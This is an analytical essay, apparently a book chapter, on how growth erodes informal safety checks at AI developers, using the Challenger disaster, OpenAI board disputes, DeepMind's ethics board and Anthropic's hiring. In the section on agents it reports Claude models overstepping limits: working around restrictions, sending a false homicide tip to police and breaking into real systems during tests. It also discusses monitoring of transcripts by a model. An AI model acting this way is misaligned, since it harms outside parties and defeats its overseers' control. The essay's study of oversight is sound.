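The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case at NASA in which vital information had no effect, although most of the people involved were not hiding anything. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew, because rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in a booster joint. The evening before, engineers at the contractor had objected that cold weather might affect the seals, but NASA managers went ahead anyway. A presidential commission later found that managers had kept this dispute from their superiors.

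Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she began studying the Challenger accident by looking for misconduct. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She found that several supposed rule violations had followed NASA's rules exactly, and came to see the accident as a mistake. Nobody had stepped in during the years of seal damage before the accident, and she blamed this on "structural secrecy, not individual secrecy". She meant that the way an organization divides its work can hide how serious a problem is, without anyone intending it.

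NASA reviewed each flight in four tiers. At the lowest, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the contradictory data. Outside safety regulators inspected only at long intervals, and they heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious. The engineers' own evidence was confusing too. A shuttle would come back with damaged seals, the engineers would make a fix, and the seals on the next few flights would come back undamaged.

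Vaughan writes that everyone involved knew about the damage but had come to regard it as an acceptable risk. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor, warned of "catastrophe" in a memo. Managers read the word as routine because at NASA it was a formal category that covered more than 700 of the shuttle's parts, though to outsiders the warning seemed a desperate alarm.

Vaughan's explanation fits those years better than it fits the final evening, when the organization's structure did not hide the engineers' direct objection from the managers who overruled it.

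Her findings also suggest that a growing company can't solve the problem just by adding procedures. NASA had far more procedures than any small AI developer, and much of the detail got lost in its reviews. The head of research at the forty-person company can read the model's answers about toxic compounds, but at a company of 1,000 the same person may receive only one line in a summary, "Chemistry: acceptable with filter." Everyone who shortened the report may have done so sensibly, since nobody at the top could read all of it. But the summary omits the chemist's doubts about particular answers, so the head of research has no reason to ask about them.

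### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI already had several hundred staff when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a news report that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, the launch was so low-key that many employees not directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realize it had happened. These employees therefore had no chance to object beforehand.

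Telling them about the launch might not have changed much. According to one employee, some of those who knew about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Within five days, OpenAI's president announced that it had a million users. Staff called the launch a "low-key research preview", and a safety researcher who heard it described that way may well have carried on with their own work. As with the O-rings, people could know about the event without knowing how much it mattered. The report does not establish whether anyone in a safety role would have asked for a delay, or how many of them missed the launch.

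OpenAI's board was not told about the ChatGPT launch in advance either, according to Helen Toner, then a member. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in a May 2024 podcast interview, quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024, *Fortune*). OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Toner had helped dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, so she had an interest in justifying that decision. She presented the launch as one of several cases in which he had withheld information.

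That is an accusation of individual secrecy, which is different from staff failing to notice a quiet launch, though the two are hard to tell apart from outside. An executive may not think to tell the board about a product they sincerely consider a minor preview, or may call it minor to avoid questions. Either way, the board was in a worse position than the staff, because its members did not share the company's lunch tables or chat channels and had little chance of hearing anything by accident.

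### OpenAI from 1,000 to 3,000 people

The engineer Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025. By his account, quoted in Willison (2025), the company grew from about 1,000 people to 3,000 in those 13 months, and by the end he was in the top 30% by length of service. The number of possible pairs of colleagues rose from 499,500 to about 4.5 million. Under the table's assumptions, the chance that a particular colleague hears of a plan would have dropped from 14% to 5%.

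French-Owen wrote that OpenAI "started like Los Alamos", the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, as a group of scientists and tinkerers working at the edge of what was known. It then happened to produce a very popular consumer product, and later wanted to sell to governments and businesses. A researcher in OpenAI's early days could have followed most of what it did. By 2025 she would also have needed to understand consumer software and government contracts, so headcount alone understates how much there was to keep up with.

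Some of the informality had survived. Most of the code sat in one huge shared repository, and nobody enforced a common style across the company. The code ranged from libraries by people with ten years at Google to throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. A shared repository is much more useful to people who already know what they are looking for than to people who don't know that a project exists.

The way OpenAI trained large models may have helped more. French-Owen wrote that most ideas began as small experiments, and those with promising results went into a bigger run. A big run needs a lot of computing power and many people, so it is hard to start one unnoticed. This gives people a natural moment to raise concerns, but it doesn't help with risky experiments that stay small.

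A company can also lose this safeguard by working faster, even if it hires nobody. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) mentions the seven-week sprint that produced OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. If news of a project takes a month to reach the right person, she hears about a year-long project near its beginning, but hears about a seven-week project when it is more than half over.

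Gizmodo described OpenAI, the company in French-Owen's account, as unusually secretive. If its teams kept information from each other as well as from outsiders, OpenAI was deliberately limiting what staff could overhear about each other's work. There is good reason to restrict information about powerful models, since a leak could help thieves or competitors, but each restriction also keeps that information from people who might have spotted a problem.

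French-Owen's account is useful because he had no obvious grievance, and he said there was no drama behind his departure. But OpenAI already had 1,000 staff when he arrived, so he could not compare it at first hand with the small laboratory it had been. He was also describing how engineers worked, and the quoted passages do not show that anyone missed a particular risk.

### Actions that no colleague took

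Overhearing works because a person who does something risky usually knows about it and may mention it. AI agents now do much of the work at leading AI developers, often while no one is watching. When an agent does something its operators did not intend, there may be no employee who knows about it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites during tests and everyday work inside the company. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases the model could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had done minimal harm.

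One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder. A Claude model that was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages sent it through a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. They then found that the site had marked the tip as spam and no investigator had received it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

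No one at Anthropic had decided to send the tip, so no one could have told a colleague about it until somebody searched the records. More meetings or a friendlier office would not have helped. Bot Mutiny also reports that the model's instructions prohibited several things, including making purchases and creating accounts, but did not rule out submitting forms. A new employee would not need a written rule to know that inventing a murder tip is wrong. Ouchi thought shared values could cover the cases that rules leave out, but the people who wrote these instructions could not count on the model's values to do so.

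Anthropic's models broke into outside computer systems during security tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and announced three incidents in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

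The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would have taken one person almost 400 years of full-time work. Anthropic therefore had little choice but to use a model, although a model may overlook the same things as the model it is checking.

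Unlike colleagues who talk in the corridor, agents can leave a detailed record. Anthropic could find out months later what had happened, whereas a team that missed a risky conversation usually can't. But a record helps only if someone thinks to search it, and in these cases no one did until the models had already acted on other people's systems. After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders even when nobody is paying attention. Access was to stay off until Anthropic could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

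Anthropic is a large company, but a small developer could run into the same difficulty, because it can use agents to multiply its activity without hiring anyone. If each person on a team of twenty starts fifty agent tasks a day, the team produces 1,000 transcripts daily. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about ten people working full-time. Team members might know each other very well and still not know what their colleagues' agents did that day.

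## Relying on a leader's word

When the chief executive of the imaginary forty-person company tells an investor that the chemist has checked the new model, the investor will probably believe it. Small developers depend on statements like this. A founder says that someone ran a test, or promises that the company will never do something, and others act on it without asking for a record.

A listener can investigate a leader's claim about a past check because it is already true or false, but nobody can verify a promise on the day the leader makes it. This applies to promises about military use and to OpenAI's 2023 promise of a share of its computing power for safety research. The listener can only ask what would happen to the leader, or the leader's successor, if the company broke the promise.

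### What checking costs

In a company of forty, anyone who doubts what the chief executive says can walk over to the chemist's desk and ask her. This takes about a minute, and it doesn't look like an accusation because people talk to her all the time. The chief executive knows how easily anyone could check, which discourages careless claims.

Once the company has a thousand people, the chemist tells her team leader, who tells the head of research, who tells the chief executive, who tells the board. Suppose each of the four relays the statement accurately 95% of the time. The chance that the board hears it correctly is then 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the board hears fifty statements a year this way, about nine will be wrong, and the chief executive will state them as confidently as the rest.

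The calculation holds only if mistakes are independent and nobody further along corrects them. In practice, a head of research who knows the chemist may notice that something sounds unlike her and correct it. But busy people tend to drop the same kind of detail, as happened in NASA's flight reviews, and this can make a real chain less reliable than calculated.

A leader's word can be wrong even if nobody in the chain lied. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. A chief executive four steps away from the chemist may have the last two and still not know what she found. A signed record lets the board read the chemist's own words. Keeping such records is a poor use of time in a company of forty, where people can simply ask her, but it is much more worthwhile in a company of a thousand, where they can't.

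### DeepMind's promised ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of its technology. The public learned of this agreement only through a leak. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who had not seen the negotiations, later told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board.

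Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the promise also existed as a legal agreement giving the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. The source was anonymous and the companies did not publish the text, so outsiders had to take even the written version on trust.

In January 2016 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well". He said that its main purpose so far was to educate its members and that its discussions were confidential. A year later DeepMind still would not tell the Guardian who the members were or what they discussed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that it was more important for a board concerned with long-term questions to be done well than quickly.

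A later history of DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, makes Hassabis's 2016 statement look rather generous. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes the book's account of a safety board meeting at Elon Musk's company SpaceX, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed a rival laboratory, OpenAI, which angered Hassabis. OpenAI was announced in December 2015, a month before Hassabis said how well the board was going. The board had met, so his statement was accurate as far as it went, but an employee reassured by it would have had no way to learn that two people at the meeting were now backing a competitor.

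DeepMind handled oversight of its health work much more openly. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) published an annual report and the names of its nine members, who included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had said they would be unpaid and free to speak in public. Outsiders could check that the panel existed and read its views, but this openness did not keep it in place. Google took over DeepMind's health team after a reorganization announced in 2018, and the panel ended.

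The founders also spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. At that point there was also no public record of what the original ethics board had done.

Another promise from the sale was that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The US Defense Department later wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), then a research scientist at DeepMind, writes that he spent March 2026 warning senior managers that Google would agree. They kept telling him, in substance, that the leadership cared about the same issues and would not sign. In late April the press reported that Google had signed, and Turner found out from a group chat.

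The managers may have been sincere, but they were predicting a decision that other people would make, and neither their rank nor their sincerity made them reliable predictors. Turner concedes that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations, and the managers' side is missing. The contract terms, however, come from press reports. They state that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but they give Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

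An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 promise. He said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous, that companies needed to work with governments, and that "nothing's changed about our principles", which had always required benefits to substantially outweigh harms. Turner replies that Google's 2018 principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and that Hassabis co-authored the February 2025 post announcing the list's removal. Hassabis may be right that circumstances justified a new policy, but his claim that nothing changed is hard to reconcile with that removal.

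Turner also mentions that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. The review could stop a project that was obviously about weapons. A contract for any lawful use gives reviewers much less to judge, because Google may never learn what the customer does with the model.

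### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to approve certain models and features before either company deployed them. The procedure was formal, but OpenAI's directors and executives still often depended on someone telling them whether a model had been through it.

In late 2022 OpenAI's board of directors discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4, which the company was preparing to release. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved all three, but that Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and found the safety board had approved only one. Hagey relied heavily on unnamed sources for the boardroom scenes, but Toner has said under her own name that Altman repeatedly gave directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety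 processes.

Altman might have heard that the features were under review and remembered this as approval. Either way, the directors had just heard that two features were approved when they were not. Toner found the error because a record existed and she had the standing to demand it. An engineer would have taken a bigger social risk by asking the chief executive for proof.

Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about this in May 2026. Hagey writes that OpenAI's independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it in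 the meeting.

When the *New York Times* reported the test in June 2024, based on what the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had said, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After looking into it further, the company acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The spokesman had probably repeated what colleagues told him. The test had taken place more than a year earlier at one of the largest companies in the world, and accurate information did not reach the reporter even though he had asked specifically about it.

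Campbell's testimony does not show that anyone in India was harmed. OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported.

The best-documented case involves Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that a lawyer then asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth. She answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *The New Yorker*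 had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. According to the website AI Directory's summary of her testimony, she sent the model to the safety board anyway. This informal check worked, and it took little more than a conversation because Murati was senior enough to ask Kwon directly. Someone three levels below her would probably have heard only that the legal department had cleared the model.

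Hagey had told much the same story a year earlier, drawing on screenshots of messages that Murati had given to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. Written messages and sworn testimony therefore support the claim that Altman and Kwon gave different accounts. They are weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he could have misread an ambiguous remark. Murati now runs a competing company, but she was testifying under oath.

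Press reports of the deposition show how easily a statement changes in the retelling. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) has Murati accusing Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* has her accusing Musk of it. Bloomberg is almost certainly wrong, because Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, the year Murati joined the company. These were professional reporters summarizing a recording, which is easier than remembering a corridor conversation.

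### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but giving no examples. Bloomberg Government reported from Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. According to TechCrunch, the directors' reasons for alarm included the test in India and the launch of ChatGPT, which Toner has said they learned about on Twitter.

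Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, later supported Toner's account of the launch in sworn testimony. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release going ahead without any communication with the board, Khaleej Times reported. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But her testimony matches what Toner had said two years earlier, and Toner had no such tie to Musk.

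The independent directors also judged Altman's honesty partly on evidence relayed by Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever had sent them a 52-page memo about Altman, much of it based on material from Murati. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever acknowledged that he had believed what Murati told him without checking some of it with the people involved, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. The screenshots did let the directors read some of Altman's words for themselves.

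Employees had even less information. The directors, who no longer trusted Altman's word, were asking about 770 people to rely on theirs. More than 700 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days under a reconstituted board, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Most of those who signed had never seen the memo, and many stood to lose money on a planned share sale if the company collapsed, so the letter is poor evidence of how honest they thought Altman was.

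Murati testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but she still wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as causes.

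Two months later Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also been a director, argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the dismissal and overseen the review, rejected their account in the same magazine, citing WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not made it necessary to replace Altman. They wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They also pointed out that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

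Taylor and Summers had seen evidence that the public had not, and their point about ChatGPT makes the failure to warn the board easier to understand. But they were describing how Altman behaved towards them after a public crisis over his candour, when he had good reason to be careful. Their experience is weak evidence of what he told directors in 2022. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so readers also have to take the new board's word for how well the evidence supports that summary.

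WilmerHale's distinction between lost trust and a safety concern is less clear for a board that depends on executives to report whether checks took place. A director who cannot believe the chief executive about whether a model passed its review no longer knows if the model is safe to release. The directors could have had this concern without thinking that any particular product was dangerous.

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* revisited the dispute in a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who discussed it in a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".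 Sutskever and Amodei later founded competing companies, but such memos are better evidence than memories collected years afterwards.

Altman gave the reporters several interviews on the record. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* remarks that he could not seem to remember much when they put the accusations to him. An honest executive who has thousands of conversations a year would forget many of them, but a dishonest one could also claim to have forgotten. If OpenAI had recorded each exemption from safety review at the time, Altman could have used the record to defend himself.

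### What the verdict against Musk decided

Much of this testimony became public because Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. Musk's own complaint was that he had relied on the word of OpenAI's leaders. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and said that they had broken their commitment to run it as a charity. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the money came without conditions. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the court had to consider whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a formal charitable trust. A signed agreement in 2015 would have made that question far easier to answer.

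On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer announced an appeal.

The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also didn't need to consider whether Microsoft had helped them do so, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff. The jury also didn't have to rule on the claim by OpenAI's lead lawyer that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

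The verdict also did not settle whether Altman had told Murati the truth. A ruling on the merits might not have settled it either, because a company can keep its charitable purpose while an executive misstates what a lawyer said, and the reverse is also possible. The verdict therefore doesn't clear Altman of the accusations about safety reviews, and the testimony is not a court's finding.

### What Anthropic told its early supporters

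Anthropic's disputed assurance was that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. No one has testified about it under oath. The evidence is recollections by investors and other outsiders, a few public statements and one leaked document.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic, said he had understood the company to have a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a long conversation in October 2022 with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that left him with the understanding that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first. Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which also invested early in Anthropic, reportedly had the same impression. All three accounts describe what a listener understood, and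 nobody has produced a recording or a letter in which Amodei makes the promise.

Anthropic's public statements from the period were softer. In a March 2023 essay, the company said it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" and gave the delayed release of the first Claude as an example. This fits what Branwen remembered, but Anthropic made no commitment there about the next model. A month later, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time. Anthropic also predicted in the document that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for others to catch up.

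A reader of that document would hardly have expected Anthropic to stay in second place. Branwen's version is barely compatible with the document, since a company could build the strongest model and not release it. But an investor would want to know how such a company planned to make money. Quite possibly, people heard different emphases and each remembered the part that mattered most to them.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. That was incompatible with a promise to release only second-best models. When someone later raised Moskovitz's account with several Anthropic employees, some replied that holding back had never been an explicit commitment and had been closer to the company's strategy in practice a couple of years earlier.

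That reply may well be accurate, and Anthropic had a sensible reason to change its strategy. Holding back was supposed to avoid speeding up a race, but by 2024 OpenAI and Google were racing anyway. A company that stayed behind them would have had less money for safety research and less influence over the industry. Critics answer that people invested in Anthropic or took jobs there partly because of what they believed it had promised, and that the company owed them an explanation when its approach changed. This criticism holds even if Amodei never meant to promise anything, because he could have corrected the misunderstanding once he learned that prominent supporters shared it.

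Dishonesty is harder to establish. Amodei might have misled his listeners on purpose, or he might have described his plans sincerely and later changed his mind. Listeners who cared about slowing the race might also have taken a cautious remark as a firm policy. Several independent recollections make a simple mishearing less likely, but they don't show which words he used.

Employees had their own informal check. Some have described meetings and chat channels where colleagues asked Amodei difficult questions and got answers they found convincing. Staff can learn what a chief executive thinks now by questioning him this way, but they could not learn what Amodei had said privately to Branwen in 2022 unless he or someone else who had been there brought it up. Anthropic's written Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, did not help, because it contained no promise to stay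 behind competitors.

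## Hiring people who share the founders' concern about risk

A chief executive's promise matters less when the staff would insist on the same thing, so founders who worry about AI risk often try to hire people who share the worry. At the imaginary forty-person company, the engineer offered to write a filter because he also didn't want the model to help a poisoner. An engineer who cared only about launching on Friday might have asked which rule required a filter, and the company had none.

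This safeguard is attractive because it covers situations nobody thought of in advance. It also seems efficient, since a few hours of interviews may save years of supervision. The warehouse managers Ouchi described relied on it when choosing whom to promote.

But caring about risk does not help people notice it. The engineer who nearly tested an email system on real customers meant no harm, and he would have passed any interview about his values. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October 2026, thought his colleagues tried to make good choices but the company was still not as careful as it needed to be.

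### Referrals, founders and the culture interview

A referral can be better evidence than any interview, because the person making it may have worked with the candidate for years and know what she does when a bad test result threatens a deadline. Anthropic's founders knew each other this way when they started. But a growing company soon runs out of such referrals. If each of forty employees can vouch for five people, the company has at most 200 people to consider, and fewer in practice because colleagues have friends in common. If it triples in size every year, it will need to hire more than 200 people within two years. New employees can recommend their own friends, but the founders are then trusting the judgement of people they hardly know.

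Some of the selection happens before anyone applies. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want their work to reduce serious global problems, has listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board. One critic complained that the listings included IT support and general software engineering roles, and that they didn't warn applicants about the companies' records. Such listings bring employers applicants who have already thought about AI risk. These applicants also know the vocabulary, which makes it harder to judge how sincere their concern is.

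Founders can meet every candidate themselves, but only for a while. Anthropic had to hire at least 215 people in 2023 to reach the headcount that Pasricha reported. If each hire took five interviews, which is a guess, that makes 1,075 interviews, or more than four every working day. By February 2026 the company had 2,500 employees, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At five interviews per hire, that growth required about twenty interviews every working day for more than two years.

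Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic puts all its candidates through a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. Interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered milder questions about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that interviewers get suggested questions but no full script, which could explain the difference.

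Anthropic has used the interview since its founding, according to its president, Daniela Amodei, who had earlier worked on recruiting at OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), she advised founders to write down their values as early as possible, with examples concrete enough that people know what they will do differently. She also recommended that interviewers assess candidates for those qualities as objectively as they can, because otherwise they may pick someone for being "sort of like me".

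Hiring at Anthropic is less informal than it may sound. The company has written values and gives every candidate the same kind of interview. According to the recruitment software vendor MokaHR, interviewers must have worked there for at least 30 days and completed several stages of training. Thirty days is a short time to absorb a tradition. The training presumably makes up for some of that, but it teaches what the company has put into words, and the company relied on shared values because of what it had not written down.

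### What an interview can detect

Even a skilled interviewer will get worse results if a smaller share of applicants care about risk. Suppose the interviewer passes 90% of the candidates who really care about risk and 30% of those who don't. The table shows who passes as the company becomes well known, and then as more of the indifferent candidates learn what to say.

| Situation | Applicants who care about risk | Indifferent applicants who pass | Share of those passing who care |
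| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little-known start-up | 60% | 30% | 82% |
| Famous company | 20% | 30% | 43% |
| Famous company, rehearsed applicants | 20% | 60% | 27% |

The numbers are invented, and real people care about risk to different degrees and for mixed reasons. But the interviewers in the two rows are equally perceptive. The early company's good result came mostly from who applied, though its founders could easily have credited the interview.

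An unproven company with an unusual mission probably put off many people who mainly wanted money. In 2026, though, a job at Anthropic was one of the most lucrative in the industry. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. The founder of one coaching company considered this sensible if it added $200,000 to a salary. The spending shows how much a candidate now stands to gain from a convincing performance of any kind, but much of the coaching is technical, so it isn't evidence that people are rehearsing moral concern.

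Anthropic seems to have noticed the problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, according to one unnamed source. Two former employees said the interview had not always included the question about worthless stock. Posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. The posters also warn future candidates to expect it.

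One person on Blind described telling an interviewer honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer did not seem to like this, though it is unclear from the post whether the answer led to a rejection. If such answers do count against candidates, the interview may turn away honest people with ordinary financial worries and admit smooth liars, which is a bad result for a company that depends on staff telling each other the truth.

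People's actions when safety costs them money would be better evidence of their concern than their statements. Anthropic has refused the US military unrestricted use of its technology and has limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Axios points out that neither choice clearly reduced overall revenue. The military dispute cost Anthropic government contracts, but its Claude app afterwards reached the top of the US app charts. Employees who supported these decisions may well have been sincere, but they have not yet had to choose between the mission and most of their savings.

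### How quickly experienced staff become a minority

Even a perfect interview would only find people who are willing to be careful. New hires still have to learn what careful work looks like at the company, mostly from existing staff. The tenure share, the fraction of staff who have been at a firm for at least a stated time, is a rough measure of how many people can teach them.

If headcount grows from N₀ to N₁ in a year and a fraction r of the original staff stays, those who stay make up r·N₀/N₁ of the new total. A company that grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people and keeps 90% of its original staff still has 900 of them, so 30% of its staff have more than a year's service. After a second year of the same growth and retention, 810 of them remain among 9,000, so 9% have more than two years' service.

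| Growth each year | Over one year's service | Over two years | Over three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| Half as many again | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| Doubling | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Tripling | 30% | 9% | 3% |

Better retention hardly changes this. If the tripling company kept every employee, the share with more than a year's service would rise from 30% to 33%. If it doubled instead and still lost a tenth of its staff, the share would be 45%. A founder who wants a higher ratio of experienced staff to newcomers has to hire more slowly.

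The formula doesn't depend on company size. When a company grows from 10 people to 30, each remaining employee has about 2.3 newcomers to teach, the same as when a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000. But at the smaller company, the nine of the original 10 who remain probably include the founders, who can work beside all 21 newcomers. At the larger company, most newcomers learn from someone who learned from someone else.

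French-Owen was in the top 30% of OpenAI employees by length of service after 13 months, which is about what the formula gives for a company that triples in a year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that three and a half years had made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". This is plausible, because even if all 375 people who worked there in February 2023 had stayed, they would have made up only an eighth of the staff by mid-2025. At most 12% of Anthropic's employees in February 2026 could have been there at the end of 2023.

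Keeping 90% of staff each year is a plausible assumption for a successful AI developer. MokaHR reports a two-year retention rate of 80% at Anthropic, equivalent to about 89% a year, and suggests that hiring for belief in the mission explains it. But Anthropic's shares were also rising fast, and people seldom leave a company when that is happening, so the retention rate is weak evidence of what employees believe.

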